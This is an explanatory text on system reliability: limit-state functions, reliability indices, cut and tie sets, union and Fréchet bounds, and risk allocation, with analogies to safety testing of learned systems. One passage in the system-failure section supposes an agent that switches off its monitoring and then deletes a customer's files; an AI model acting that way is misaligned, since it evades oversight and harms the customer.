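# System reliability bounds when failure is defined by many limit states

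## One limit state, its design point and its reliability index

Structural reliability is the branch of engineering that estimates how likely a structure is to fail to meet its design requirements. Most structures can fail in several ways. A beam can snap, buckle or sag too far, and a bridge has hundreds of members, some of which would make it collapse if they failed. Engineers can often estimate the probability of each kind of failure on its own. It is harder to estimate the probability that at least one of them happens, because adding the separate probabilities double-counts the occasions when two failures happen together, and how often that happens depends on what the failures have in common. The same problem arises for a learned system, such as a neural network that steers a vehicle or a language model that answers questions, when its developers judge it on many safety criteria at once.

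Any method for combining failures requires a precise description of each one, so this section begins with a system that can fail in only one way.

### Limit-state functions and failure events

*Structural Reliability Methods* (Ditlevsen and Madsen, 2005) defines a limit state as a condition in which the structure is just about to violate some requirement. The book's simplest example is a rope that hangs from a hook and carries a weight. The rope's strength r and the weight s are both uncertain. The rope holds if r is larger than s, so the function g = r − s is positive when the rope holds and negative when it breaks. The rope may also have to stretch by no more than some length δ. A rope of length l, cross-section a and elasticity E stretches by ls/(aE), which gives a second function, g = δaE − ls, that also depends on the weight s.

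Let x denote the uncertain inputs. The *limit-state function* g_i(x) is positive when the system meets criterion i and zero or negative otherwise. The *failure event* F_i is the set of inputs for which g_i(x) ≤ 0, and p_i is its probability. The limit-state surface is the boundary where g_i(x) = 0. It is a curve for two inputs and an ordinary surface for three. With more inputs it has more dimensions, but the geometry works the same way.

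Many different functions can describe the same failure event. Haukaas (2024), in *The Basic Reliability Problem*, lists three for a strength R and a load S: R − S, 1 − S/R and ln(R/S). For positive R and S, all three always have the same sign, so they give the same failures with the same probability. Their magnitudes differ, however, which caused considerable trouble in the early years of the subject.

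### Distance in standard normal space

Strengths and loads have different units and vary by different amounts, so distances between raw inputs mean little. Engineers therefore work in *standard normal space*, where every input is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. An independent normal input x with mean μ and standard deviation σ becomes u = (x − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations x is from its mean. Other transformations convert non-normal or dependent inputs into independent standard normal variables.

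In these coordinates the probability density at a point u is proportional to exp(−|u|²/2), where |u| is the distance from the origin. The density is the same in every direction and falls quickly with distance. If the origin is safe, the most likely failure point is therefore the one nearest the origin, called the *design point*. Its distance from the origin is the *reliability index* β, and the unit vector from the origin towards it is the *direction vector* α, so the design point is βα.

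When the limit-state surface is a plane, β fixes the failure probability exactly. A plane at distance β from the origin, at right angles to α, consists of the points where α·u = β. Failure is everything on or beyond it, where α·u ≥ β. Now α·u is the sum α_1u_1 + α_2u_2 + … + α_nu_n, a weighted sum of independent standard normal variables. Such a sum is itself normal. Its mean is 0 and its variance is α_1² + α_2² + … + α_n², which equals 1 because α has unit length. The probability of failure is then the probability that one standard normal variable reaches β:

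p = 1 − Φ(β) = Φ(−β),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. The number of inputs has dropped out. Only the movement along α matters, whether there are two inputs or two thousand.

| β | p = Φ(−β) | About one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.28 × 10⁻² | 44 |
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 740 |
| 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 31,600 |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 million |

Each unit increase in β reduces the failure probability by a larger factor than the one before. The factor is 17 between β = 2 and β = 3, and 110 between β = 4 and β = 5.

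### A load and a strength

An example from lecture notes by Sørensen, in *Structural Reliability*, has just two independent normal inputs. The strength R has mean 3.5 and standard deviation 0.25, and the load S has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.3, in the same units. The limit-state function is g = R − S. Substituting R = 3.5 + 0.25u_R and S = 2 + 0.3u_S gives

g = 1.5 + 0.25u_R − 0.3u_S.

This is linear, so the surface is a straight line. Its distance from the origin is the constant term divided by the length of the coefficient vector:

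β = 1.5 / √(0.25² + 0.3²) = 1.5 / 0.3905 = 3.84.

The function falls fastest when u_R decreases and u_S increases in proportion to their coefficients, so α = (−0.25, 0.3)/0.3905 = (−0.64, 0.77). The failure probability is p = Φ(−3.84) ≈ 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 16,000.

The design point βα is (−2.46, 2.95). In the original units, the strength there is 3.5 − 0.25 × 2.46 = 2.885 and the load is 2 + 0.3 × 2.95 = 2.885. The two are equal because the design point lies on the failure boundary. The most likely failure therefore combines a rather weak specimen with a rather heavy load, and neither is as extreme as it would have to be if the other stayed at its mean. Song explains in *Topics in Structural Reliability* that, for independent inputs, the square of each component of α is that input's share of the uncertainty in g. Here the shares are 41% for the strength and 59% for the load. The signs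 of the components show that failure lies towards lower strength and higher load.

The index is measured as a distance because the simpler ratio, the mean of g divided by its standard deviation, can change when g is replaced by an equivalent function. For this linear g, the distance and the ratio are equal. Early practice extended the ratio to non-linear functions by linearising g at the mean values of the inputs. With ln(R/S) in place of R − S, the same load and strength then give an index of 3.37, and with 1 − S/R they give 4.51. Converted to probabilities, these are 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, which differ by a factor of more than a hundred for the same failure event. Song works through a similar pair of equivalent functions with the same result, and Ditlevsen and Madsen show that replacing g by its cube divides the index by three.

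A. M. Hasofer and N. C. Lind removed the defect in 1974 by defining β as the distance from the origin to the surface, which is the same however one writes g. According to Der Kiureghian, in *Structural and System Reliability*, Ang and Cornell acknowledged the problem four months after Hasofer and Lind published the solution, in the closing discussion of the paper that brought the older method to its full form.

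### Curved surfaces

Most limit-state surfaces are curved. The *first-order approximation*, usually called FORM (first-order reliability method), replaces the surface with its tangent plane at the design point and takes p ≈ Φ(−β). The error is the probability between the surface and the plane. It is often small because the two touch where failure is most likely and separate only as the probability density falls. If the surface curves around the origin, the failure region includes points that the plane leaves out, so Φ(−β) is too low, whereas it is too high if the surface curves away from the origin.

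Köhler (2021), in *Aspects of Structural Safety*, gives an example with three independent normal inputs. A steel rod carries a pull of 1,500 newtons on average, with a standard deviation of 300. Its yield stress has mean 350 and standard deviation 35 newtons per square millimetre, and its cross-section has mean 10 and standard deviation 1 square millimetres. The limit-state function is yield stress times area minus pull, and the product makes the surface curved. Nobody knows the design point in advance, so Köhler finds it by iteration:

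1. Guess β and α.
2. Compute the gradient of g at the point βα. The direction in which g falls fastest is the new α.
3. Move along that direction until g = 0. The distance from the origin is the new β.
4. Repeat until the values settle.

Starting from β = 3, five rounds give β = 3.7448 and p ≈ 9.02 × 10⁻⁵. Numerical integration over the three inputs gives 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, so the tangent plane underestimates the failure probability by about a tenth, which is accurate enough for most purposes. The error is larger in Song's example of a member under two bending moments and an axial force, where correcting for curvature lowers the first-order index from 2.466 to about 2.35 and raises the failure probability from 0.0068 to 0.0094.

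The correction for curvature has a simple form, which K. Breitung derived in 1984:

p ≈ Φ(−β) × (1 − βκ_1)^(−1/2) × … × (1 − βκ_(n−1))^(−1/2).

The κ's are the principal curvatures of the surface at the design point, positive where it bends around the origin. The formula becomes exact as β grows, provided the surface scales in proportion to β. Ditlevsen and Madsen use it to decide when a surface is "almost plane". If one tolerates an error of 5% in β, the curvatures must add up to no more than about a tenth of β. An error of that size can more than double the failure probability. At β = 4, for example, a true value of 3.8 raises it from 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁵.

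Small curvatures also add up when there are many inputs. Ditlevsen and Madsen take the extreme case where failure is everything outside a sphere (or its equivalent in other dimensions) centred on the origin, so every point of the surface is a design point. With a radius of 3, the first-order approximation gives a failure probability of 0.00135 whatever the number of inputs. The true probability is 0.011 with two inputs and 0.53 with ten, and it approaches 1 as the number grows. Few practical surfaces look like this, but the example is a reason not to rely on β alone when a surface curves in many directions at once.

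### Margins and verdicts in a learned system

The definitions apply to a learned system with little change. The uncertain inputs are the conditions in which it operates. For a neural controller, these might be the starting position, the wind and the sensor noise. For a language model, they are the prompts and any random draws the model makes while answering. Each safety criterion i has one limit-state function g_i, and p_i is the probability that the system violates that criterion on an input from the assumed distribution. Because p_i depends on this distribution, it can change when a model moves from office work to medical advice, even if the model itself stays the same.

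Some criteria measure how close a passing run came to failing. Suppose a vehicle must stay at least half a metre from any obstacle. Its limit-state function can be the smallest clearance during the run minus half a metre, which is a *continuous margin*. Runs with margins of 40 centimetres and 2 centimetres both pass, but the second came close to failing, and an engineer can ask which small change in the wind would have reduced its margin to zero. Where the margin varies smoothly with the inputs, the engineer can search for a design point in the same way as for the steel rod.

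Suppose a reviewer gives a model's answer a *pass/fail verdict*, marking it acceptable or not. A limit-state function equal to +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail satisfies the definition, but it is flat everywhere except at the boundary, where it jumps, so its gradient gives the search no direction to follow. Köhler's iteration requires a differentiable function, and Sørensen advises engineers to choose one whenever they can, but they can't do so with verdicts alone.

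For a pass/fail verdict, one can still estimate the failure probability p by counting. If 3 of 1,000 sampled prompts produce a bad answer, p is about 0.003. Ditlevsen and Madsen define a generalised reliability index as −Φ⁻¹(p), which here is 2.75, but this only restates p on another scale and gives no direction vector. The missing vector matters once there is a second criterion, because two criteria that each have an index of 2.75 may fail on the same prompts or on entirely different ones. The angle between direction vectors gives a first estimate of this overlap for two smooth margins, but for two verdicts one has to count the prompts on which both fail. Methods that use only the probabilities p_i, or the joint probabilities of pairs, therefore work with either kind of criterion, whereas methods built on β_i and α_i need continuous margins.

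A developer can have a second model rate each answer from 0 to 1 and treat the distance from a pass mark as the margin. This helps only if the score changes gradually as an answer gets worse. The inputs also need coordinates in which a small step makes sense. Wind speed is such a coordinate, but it is much less clear which failing prompt is nearest to a given prompt.

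## Series, parallel and mixed systems of failure events

A chain breaks if any one of its links breaks. If a weight hangs from two chains that could each carry it alone, both must break before it falls. TU Delft's *System Reliability*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, compares these cases with flood defences. A ring of dike segments lets water in as soon as one segment fails, but if there is a second ring inside it, the land there stays dry until that ring fails too.

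Take m failure events F_1, …, F_m. A *series system* fails if at least one of them happens, so its failure event is their union:

F = F_1 ∪ F_2 ∪ … ∪ F_m.

A *parallel system* fails only if all of them happen on the same input, so its failure event is their intersection:

F = F_1 ∩ F_2 ∩ … ∩ F_m.

In either case the system failure probability P_F is the probability of F.

Most systems mix the two. Each of the two chains is a series system of links, for example, and together they form a parallel system of chains. Papaioannou and Straub (2024), in *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes*, write the general case as a union of intersections:

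F = C_1 ∪ C_2 ∪ … ∪ C_K, where C_k is the intersection of the events F_i with i in c_k.

Each c_k is a *cut set*, a group of failure events that make the system fail if they all occur. In a series system, every event is a cut set by itself. A parallel system has a single cut set that contains all the events.

### Cut sets and tie sets

Ditlevsen and Madsen prove that this form covers every *coherent* system, meaning one that a further component failure never repairs. A component is whatever F_i describes, such as a bar or a criterion. On any given input, each of the m components has either failed or not, so there are 2^m possible states. Suppose the system fails when only components 1 and 2 have failed. By coherence, it also fails when any of the others have failed as well. Together these states make up the event F_1 ∩ F_2. Repeating this step for every state in which the system fails expresses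 system failure as a union of intersections. Many of the intersections are redundant, since {1, 2, 3} adds nothing once {1, 2} is on the list. The groups that remain are the *minimal cut sets*, which would no longer guarantee system failure if any member were dropped.

The same argument works for survival. Let S_i be the set of inputs on which component i works. A *tie set* is a group of components that keeps the system working as long as all its members work, whatever the rest do. The system survives if at least one minimal tie set is intact, so its safe set is a union of intersections of the S_i. De Morgan's rules then give the failure event. They state that the complement of a union is the intersection of the complements, and the complement of an intersection is the union of the complements. Hence

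The system fails when at least one failure event F_i occurs in every minimal tie set. The system failure event is therefore F = T_1 ∩ T_2 ∩ … ∩ T_L, where T_k is the union of the events F_i with i in the k-th minimal tie set.

The system fails when every tie set has at least one failed member. Any coherent system is therefore both a series system of parallel systems and a parallel system of series systems.

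Haukaas (2024), in *System Reliability*, has an example with four components, which he pictures as bridges on the roads between two cities. The minimal cut sets are {3, 4} and {1, 2, 4}. One road crosses only bridge 4. The other crosses bridge 3 and then offers a choice between bridges 1 and 2. Traffic stops if bridge 4 closes together with either bridge 3 or both of the others, so

F = (F_3 ∩ F_4) ∪ (F_1 ∩ F_2 ∩ F_4).

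Of the 16 states, five are failures. Four of them have bridges 3 and 4 closed, and in the fifth only bridge 3 is open. The minimal tie sets are {4}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, the three ways to keep a road open. Picking one member from each tie set in every possible way, then discarding any group that contains a smaller one, recovers the minimal cut sets. Here the picks give {3, 4}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, and the last two are redundant because they contain {3, 4}.

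Suppose each bridge closes independently with probability 0.1. The cut sets {3, 4} and {1, 2, 4} have probabilities 0.01 and 0.001, and both occur together with probability 0.0001, so P_F = 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0109. (Without independence, the separate probabilities only bound P_F, and linear programming can find the bounds.) Making the cut sets mutually exclusive avoids the subtraction, but Haukaas shows that the wrong choice of added condition can leave out a failure state. Adding "bridge 1 is open" to {3, 4} removes the overlap but also excludes the state in which 1, 3 and 4 are closed and 2 is open. The sum is then 0.0100, which is too low by 0.0009, the probability of that state. Adding "bridge 3 is open" to {1, 2, 4} instead gives the right answer.

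Ditlevsen and Madsen's larger example is a truss of ten bars, one more than it needs to stay rigid. It stays rigid if any one of bars 1 to 6 fails, but becomes a mechanism that moves freely if two of them fail or if any of bars 7 to 10 fails. Each of the six minimal tie sets therefore contains all the bars except one of bars 1 to 6. The nineteen minimal cut sets are the four single bars {7}, {8}, {9} and {10} and the 6 × 5/2 = 15 pairs from bars 1 to 6. Only seven of the 1,024 states are safe, namely the one with no failed bar and the six with a single failure among bars 1 to 6.

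A diagram of the nineteen cut sets would show bar 1 five times, once for each of its partners. Because components can repeat in this way, Huseby and Dahl (2022) warn in *Risk- and Reliability Analysis with Applications* that such a diagram may not look like the physical system. They add that finding all the minimal sets of a large system takes a great deal of computing time.

### Coherence

Esary and Marshall (1963), in *System Structure and the Existence of a System Life*, call a system coherent if it works when all its components work, fails when none do, and never gets worse when a component improves. They prove that if every component works without interruption until it fails, and then stays failed, a coherent system does the same. An engineer can therefore tell whether the system failed at any time during a period by checking it once, at the end.

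Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews, in *Analysis of Non-coherent Fault Trees Using Ternary Decision Diagrams*, describe a system that breaks the rule because an additional failure can prevent an accident. Car A approaches a red light with car B behind it, while car C has the right of way. The three possible failures are that A doesn't stop, that B doesn't stop and that C doesn't move off. A collision happens if A runs the light and hits a moving C, or if A stops and B runs into the back of it. When B and C both fail, B hits A if A stops. If A fails too, it drives across an empty junction and there is no collision.

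Cut sets can't describe this system because its causes of failure include components that work. The causes are "A fails and C works", "B fails and A works" and, less obviously, "B fails and C works", which leads to a collision whether or not A works.

### When the order of failures matters

The analysis of the truss was based only on whether the remaining bars form a rigid shape, not on how strong they are. Ditlevsen and Madsen add that such lists may have little to do with the truss's reliability. Suppose the bars are brittle, so that a bar loses all its force when it breaks and the other bars must take up that force at once. For some combinations of strength and stiffness, bar 1 always breaks first and the extra force then breaks others. Whether the truss collapses then depends only on bar 1, although bar 1 is not a cut set by itself in the list above.

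The difficulty is that F_2, "bar 2 fails", is no longer one fixed set of inputs. Whether bar 2 fails under given final loads depends on which bars have already gone, and that can depend on how the loads arrived. Many published algorithms settle the matter with a rule of the following kind:

1. Put the elements that might fail in some order, and apply the full final loads to the intact structure.
2. If the first element in the order holds, count the structure as stable for that order.
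3. If it doesn't hold, remove it (or leave only the force it can still carry), recalculate the forces and test the next element.
4. Go through every possible order, and call the loads safe only if the structure is stable in all of them.

With ten elements there are 3,628,800 orders. Ditlevsen and Madsen, however, object to the meaning of such rules rather than the computation they require. They call them "jury definitions" because they fix which loads are safe by decree, without deriving this from how the loads develop. People who use these rules often suggest, on vague grounds, that they correspond to *proportional loading*, in which all loads grow from zero in a fixed ratio.

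Their counterexample is a small elastic frame that carries two loads, x and y, and can break at two points. Both points are brittle and turn into free hinges once they break. Scaled to convenient units, the conditions are:

| State of the frame | Point 1 holds if | Point 2 holds if |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3x + 5y < 3 | 3x − 3y < 2 |
| Point 2 broken | y < 27/64 ≈ 0.42 | – |
| Point 1 broken | – | y < 18/64 ≈ 0.28 |

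For the same strengths and final loads x = 0.8 and y = 0.35, whether the frame stands depends on the order of loading. If x comes first, point 2 breaks when x reaches 0.67. Point 1 then has to carry y alone, and the frame stands because 0.35 is below 0.42. If y comes first, point 1 breaks instead, when x reaches about 0.42. Point 2 can then withstand only y = 0.28, so it breaks as well and the frame collapses. The rule above classes these loads as unsafe, which is correct only if y comes first.

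The rule can also class a frame as safe when it would collapse. If the loads increase in proportion to x = 0.1 and y = 0.5, nothing breaks, and the rule classes these final loads as safe. Ditlevsen and Madsen reach the same loads by a different path, in which x rises to 0.9, y rises to 0.1, x falls back to 0.1, and y rises to 0.5. Point 2 breaks as x rises to 0.9 and stays broken when x falls. When y later passes 0.42, point 1 also breaks and the frame collapses. The rule classes every pair of loads along this path as safe. Engineers had claimed that the rule was cautious for any loading path, but this example shows that the claim needs restrictions on the path.

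The failure of a ductile structure is largely independent of its load history. A perfectly plastic element yields at its limit but continues to carry the force it has reached, so its failure doesn't transfer its whole load to neighbouring elements. Under the usual assumptions of plasticity theory, the structure is safe whenever some distribution of internal forces balances the loads without exceeding any element's strength. This condition depends only on the final loads. For brittle structures, the analyst has to include the load history among the uncertain inputs or assume a particular history. The review *Structural System Reliability* (2021) therefore separates methods for system events that a logical formula can express from methods for failures in sequence.

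### Choosing what counts as system failure

In a structural analysis, the terms series and parallel describe how the analyst defines failure, not how the members are physically arranged. If failure means that any bar of the ten-bar truss breaks, the truss is a series system of ten events. If failure means collapse, and the analyst ignores the redistribution of forces, it is the mixed system with nineteen cut sets. Suppose, for illustration, that each bar fails independently with probability 0.01. Then P_F for the same truss is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096 under the first definition and 0.041 under the second.

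Thoft-Christensen (2008), in *Papers*, arranges definitions of system failure in levels. Level 0 uses only the lowest element reliability index, which is too optimistic because other elements can fail too. Level 1 treats the structure as a series system of single elements. At level 2 the structure fails when a pair of elements fails, so it is a series system of parallel pairs, and level 3 does the same with triples. To find the pairs, Thoft-Christensen removes one critical element, puts back any force it can still carry if it is ductile, and recalculates the reliability indices of the others. The new indices describe the damaged structure and so account for the shifted load, but each element removed requires a new structural analysis. For a structure with no spare members, level 1 failure is the same as collapse, since the loss of any member brings the whole structure down.

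The same choice arises with a learned system. Suppose a developer tests whether a language model reveals private data, gives instructions for making a weapon or invents a medical dose. If any of these counts as a failure, the model is a series system with F = F_1 ∪ F_2 ∪ F_3. Now suppose a filter checks each answer, and the developer counts only harm that reaches the user. Now let F_1 be "the model writes a dangerous answer" and F_2 be "the filter would pass that answer". Harm requires both events, so this is a parallel system with the single cut set {1, 2}. Its failure probability is p_12, which equals p_1p_2 only if the two events are independent. They would not be independent if the filter tended to fail on the same inputs as the model.

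Coherence also needs checking here. A model that agrees to explain how to make a poison violates one criterion. If it also gets the chemistry wrong, it violates a second criterion, accuracy, and the answer may be harmless as a result. The system is coherent if failure means violating any criterion, but not if failure means that someone can make the poison, because the second violation can then prevent the failure.

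For an agent that takes many actions, the order of events can matter, as it does in the brittle frame. If the agent switches off its monitoring and then deletes a customer's files, nobody intervenes, but if it tries to delete the files first, the monitor may stop it before it does anything else. The two runs look the same in a list that records only "monitoring off" and "deletion attempted". The developer can tell them apart by defining the limit-state function on the whole run, for instance as the number of files intact at the end minus the number required.

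## Bounds that use only the separate failure probabilities

Suppose three teams test a language model on separate samples from the same distribution of prompts. They find that it reveals private data on 0.2% of prompts, gives dangerous instructions on 0.1% and invents a medical dose on 0.5%. As a series system, the model has p_1 = 0.002, p_2 = 0.001 and p_3 = 0.005. Its failure probability P_F is at least 0.005, because every invented dose is a failure, and at most 0.008, the sum of the three probabilities. P_F equals 0.008 only if no prompt causes more than one kind of failure.

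The *simple bounds* extend this reasoning to any number of events. They require only the probabilities p_i, which must all refer to the same distribution of inputs. If each team had used a different kind of prompt, the bounds would not apply.

### Series systems

A union contains each of its members, so P_F is at least as large as the largest p_i. For the upper bound, let N be the number of failure events that happen on a random input. The average of N is the sum of the p_i, since each event contributes its own probability. An input that violates three criteria counts three times towards this average but only once towards P_F, so P_F can't exceed the sum. Hence

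max p_i ≤ P_F ≤ min(1, Σ p_i).

The inequality P_F ≤ Σ p_i is *Boole's inequality*, or the *union bound*. The sum exceeds P_F by the average number of failures beyond the first.

Both the lower bound, max p_i, and the upper bound, min(1, Σ p_i), are attainable. Suppose every failure event depends only on one number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If F_i happens whenever U is below p_i, the most probable event happens whenever any other does, so P_F = max p_i. For the upper bound, suppose instead that intervals of lengths p_1, p_2, …, p_m lie end to end, starting from 0, and that F_i happens when U falls in the i-th interval. If the lengths add up to at most 1, no two events happen together, so P_F = Σ p_i. If they add up to more than 1, the intervals wrap round to 0 and cover the whole range, so P_F = 1.

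The separate probabilities are the same in both arrangements. Choosing between the arrangements with a biased coin toss for each input can give any value of P_F in between, depending on the bias. The p_i alone therefore can't give a tighter bound without information about how the failures overlap, such as the joint probabilities of pairs.

### Parallel systems

An intersection lies inside each of its members, so the failure probability of a parallel system is at most the smallest p_i. The lower bound comes from applying Boole's inequality to survival. The system survives if at least one component works, and component i works with probability 1 − p_i. The survival probability is therefore at most the sum of these, which is m − Σ p_i, and so

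max(0, Σ p_i − (m − 1)) ≤ P_F ≤ min p_i.

Nested failure events attain the upper bound. To attain the lower one, place the survival intervals, of lengths 1 − p_i, end to end.

The lower bound is zero unless the components are very unreliable. With two components, it is positive only if their failure probabilities add up to more than 1. Suppose a model writes a dangerous answer on 1% of prompts, and a filter would pass the model's answer on 5% of prompts. The probability that a dangerous answer reaches the user is between 0 and 1%. It would be 0.05% if the two events were independent, but the separate rates are also consistent with a filter that passes every dangerous answer.

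George Boole gave limits of this kind in 1854, in *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought*. Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in 1935, and both the series and parallel versions are now called *Fréchet bounds*. C. A. Cornell applied bounds on system reliability to structures in *Bounds on the Reliability of Structural Systems* (1967). He argued that the failure modes of many civil engineering structures are closer to perfect dependence than to the independence that engineers often assumed. If so, max p_i is a reasonable estimate of P_F as well as a bound.

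Zhao, Zhong and Ang (2007), in *Estimating Joint Failure Probability of Series Structural Systems*, list six collapse modes for a small frame, with probabilities of 4.95, 1.45, 1.42, 1.42, 0.54 and 0.38, all times 10⁻⁴. The simple bounds on P_F are therefore 4.95 × 10⁻⁴ and 10.17 × 10⁻⁴. A simulation with 10 million samples gives 6.15 × 10⁻⁴, much nearer the lower bound, because the modes involve the same few loads and members and so often occur together. The bounds differ by a factor of only about two because one mode accounts for nearly half of the sum.

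### The product formula and its condition

If the failure events are independent, the probability that none of them happens is the product of the factors 1 − p_i. The failure probability of a series system is then

P_F = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_m).

This value is never larger than the sum of the p_i, but it is not a valid upper bound for series systems without a condition on dependence. Zhao and colleagues, citing Cornell, give it as the upper bound without stating such a condition.

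Suppose a model wrongly refuses a harmless request on 40% of prompts and wrongly complies with a harmful one on another 40%. No prompt is both harmless and harmful, so the two failures cannot occur together and P_F = 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The product formula underestimates this as 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

The formula is an upper bound exactly when the probability that all criteria hold is at least the product of their separate probabilities of holding. For two events, this means p_12 ≥ p_1p_2, so the failures coincide at least as often as they would if they were independent. With three or more events, checking the pairs is not enough. For example, for two fair coin tosses, let F_1 be "the first shows heads", F_2 "the second shows heads" and F_3 "the coins match". Each event has probability 1/2 and every pair is independent. At least one of the three always happens, because if neither coin shows heads,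 the coins match. P_F is therefore 1, but the formula gives 0.875.

For normal variables, a result that David Slepian proved in 1962 supplies a condition that involves only pairs. Let Z_1, …, Z_m and Y_1, …, Y_m be two sets of jointly normal variables, all with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the correlation between Z_i and Z_j is at least as large as that between Y_i and Y_j, for every pair. *Slepian's inequality* then states that, for any thresholds b_i,

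P(Z_1 ≤ b_1, …, Z_m ≤ b_m) ≥ P(Y_1 ≤ b_1, …, Y_m ≤ b_m).

If criterion i fails when Z_i reaches β_i and the Y_i are independent, the right-hand side of the inequality is the product of the Φ(β_i), which equals the product of the factors 1 − p_i. The product formula is therefore an upper bound if the margins are jointly normal and none of their correlations is negative. If none of the correlations is positive, the inequality reverses and the formula is a lower bound.

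Slepian's inequality, applied to −Z_i, also shows that a parallel system's P_F is at least the product of the p_i when the correlations are non-negative. An engineer who multiplies the failure probabilities of positively correlated safeguards therefore either underestimates the probability that they all fail or gets it exactly right. The inequality does not hold in general for non-normal variables.

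The product formula improves little on the sum when failures are rare, because the sum exceeds it by at most (Σ p_i)²/2. For the frame, the two upper bounds differ by about 0.04%. For ten criteria that each fail on 5% of inputs, the sum is 0.50 and the product formula gives 0.40. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) allows the formula only where an engineer can reliably verify independence. The union bound is the safer default because it needs no such check.

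### How the width grows with the number of events

The upper bound is at most m times the lower one, and exactly m times when all the p_i are equal and their sum is below 1. The table below shows the bounds when p_i = 10⁻⁵ for every event. Its last two columns give the corresponding values of the reliability index of the whole system, −Φ⁻¹(P_F).

| Number of events | Lower bound on P_F | Upper bound on P_F | Index at lower bound | Index at upper bound |
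|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.26 | 3.89 |
| 20 | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.26 | 3.54 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 4.26 | 3.09 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 4.26 | 2.33 |

Only mutually exclusive events attain the upper bound exactly, but independent events come very close when failures are rare. Twenty independent events with probability 10⁻⁵ each give P_F = 1.9998 × 10⁻⁴, compared with an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁴. For rare failures, the lower bound therefore corresponds to complete overlap and the upper bound is very near independence, and real systems can lie anywhere between them.

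A factor of 20 in failure probability makes only a modest difference to β. The tail of the normal distribution falls roughly as exp(−β²/2), so multiplying a small probability by m lowers the index by about (ln m)/β. For m = 20 and β = 4.26, this gives 3.0/4.26 = 0.70, close to the actual difference of 0.72. The simple bounds are often good enough for an engineer who wants to know whether a structure's index is nearer 4 than 2.

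The interval can be too wide to show whether a system meets a stated probability target. The 20-event system meets a target of P_F below 3 × 10⁻⁴ whatever the dependence between events, and it misses a target of 5 × 10⁻⁶ because the probability of a single event already exceeds that. But a target of 10⁻⁴ falls inside the interval, so the separate probabilities aren't enough to determine whether the system meets it.

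One remedy is to make each event rarer. If 20 events are equally likely, each must have a probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ to guarantee a system failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴. This raises each event's reliability index from 4.26 to 4.42, for which a slightly thicker beam may be enough. But a developer who relies on pass/fail verdicts has to demonstrate a failure rate 20 times smaller than the target, which takes about 20 times as many test runs as demonstrating the target itself.

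### Dividing a risk budget

The union bound also gives a design rule. A designer can guarantee P_F ≤ q by assigning each criterion a maximum failure probability q_i, with the q_i adding up to q, and making sure that p_i ≤ q_i. Then P_F ≤ Σ p_i ≤ Σ q_i = q, however the failures depend on one another. Control engineers call this *risk allocation*.

The simplest choice is to give every limit state the same budget. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives an example in which aircraft systems accounted for about four accidents per 10 million flight hours and the objective was less than one. A large aircraft was assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so the equal share for each condition is 10⁻⁷/100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

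Equal shares can be wasteful, as work on vehicle control has shown. A *predictive controller* plans several steps ahead, and a *joint chance constraint* limits the probability that the plan violates any constraint at any step. Ten steps with two constraints each give 20 failure events. If the position error is normally distributed, each budget q_i requires a safety margin of −Φ⁻¹(q_i) standard deviations. The margin is 2.81 standard deviations for a budget of 0.0025 and 2.33 for a budget of 0.01.

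Blackmore, Li and Williams divided the risk equally in 2006. Two years later, Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, let the budgets vary:

1. Start with equal budgets and find the cheapest plan that respects the resulting margins.
2. Identify the constraints for which the plan leaves more room than its margin requires, and reduce their budgets.
3. Share the freed risk among the constraints that restrict the plan.
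4. Find the cheapest plan again, and repeat until the cost stops falling.

The cost can't rise between rounds because step 2 leaves the old plan admissible and step 3 only relaxes the constraints. On 237 random problems with a permitted risk of 0.05, the plans had an average failure probability of 0.038. An older method, which bounds the uncertainty with an ellipsoid, kept the failure probability below 10⁻⁵ but at almost four times the cost. The iteration isn't guaranteed to find the best allocation, but it usually matched or beat the slower methods that Ono and Williams tried.

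Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, use a racing car to explain the gain from dividing the permitted risk unequally. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver takes that risk only at the corner. They also tested a vehicle that had to pass a randomly placed obstacle with a permitted risk of 0.01. Over 100 runs, dividing this risk equally gave an average failure probability of 0.00022, about a forty-fifth of the limit. Optimising the division raised it to 0.0095 and reduced the control cost from 0.726 to 0.672, but increased the computation time from 0.4 to 25 seconds.

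Most of the conservatism came from the equal budgets, which assigned most of the permitted risk to constraints that the vehicle was unlikely to violate anyway. After the planner reallocated that risk, the union bound accounted for at most the difference between 0.0095 and 0.01. Ono and colleagues calculate that the bound adds no conservatism if violations are mutually exclusive and very little if they are independent. In the worst case, all N violations coincide, and with equal budgets the true failure probability is only 1/N of the permitted one.

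Obstacles complicate the planning because a path can pass on either side. *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles* (Blackmore, Ono and Williams, 2011) handles such problems with branch and bound, a search that discards groups of options shown to be no better than the best plan so far.

The same method works when the controller uses a model identified from data. Calafiore uses a linear model to predict a nonlinear system four steps ahead and compares the predictions with 120 held-out runs. The margin for each step is one of the largest errors at that step, and the four risk budgets sum to 0.22. The controller then chooses the largest constant input that keeps the predicted output plus the margin below a limit.

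| Budgets for steps 1 to 4 | Mean input | Mean probability of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 | 0.349 | 0.0174 |
| 0.055 for each step | 0.333 | 0.0123 |
| 0.07, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.237 | 0.0025 |

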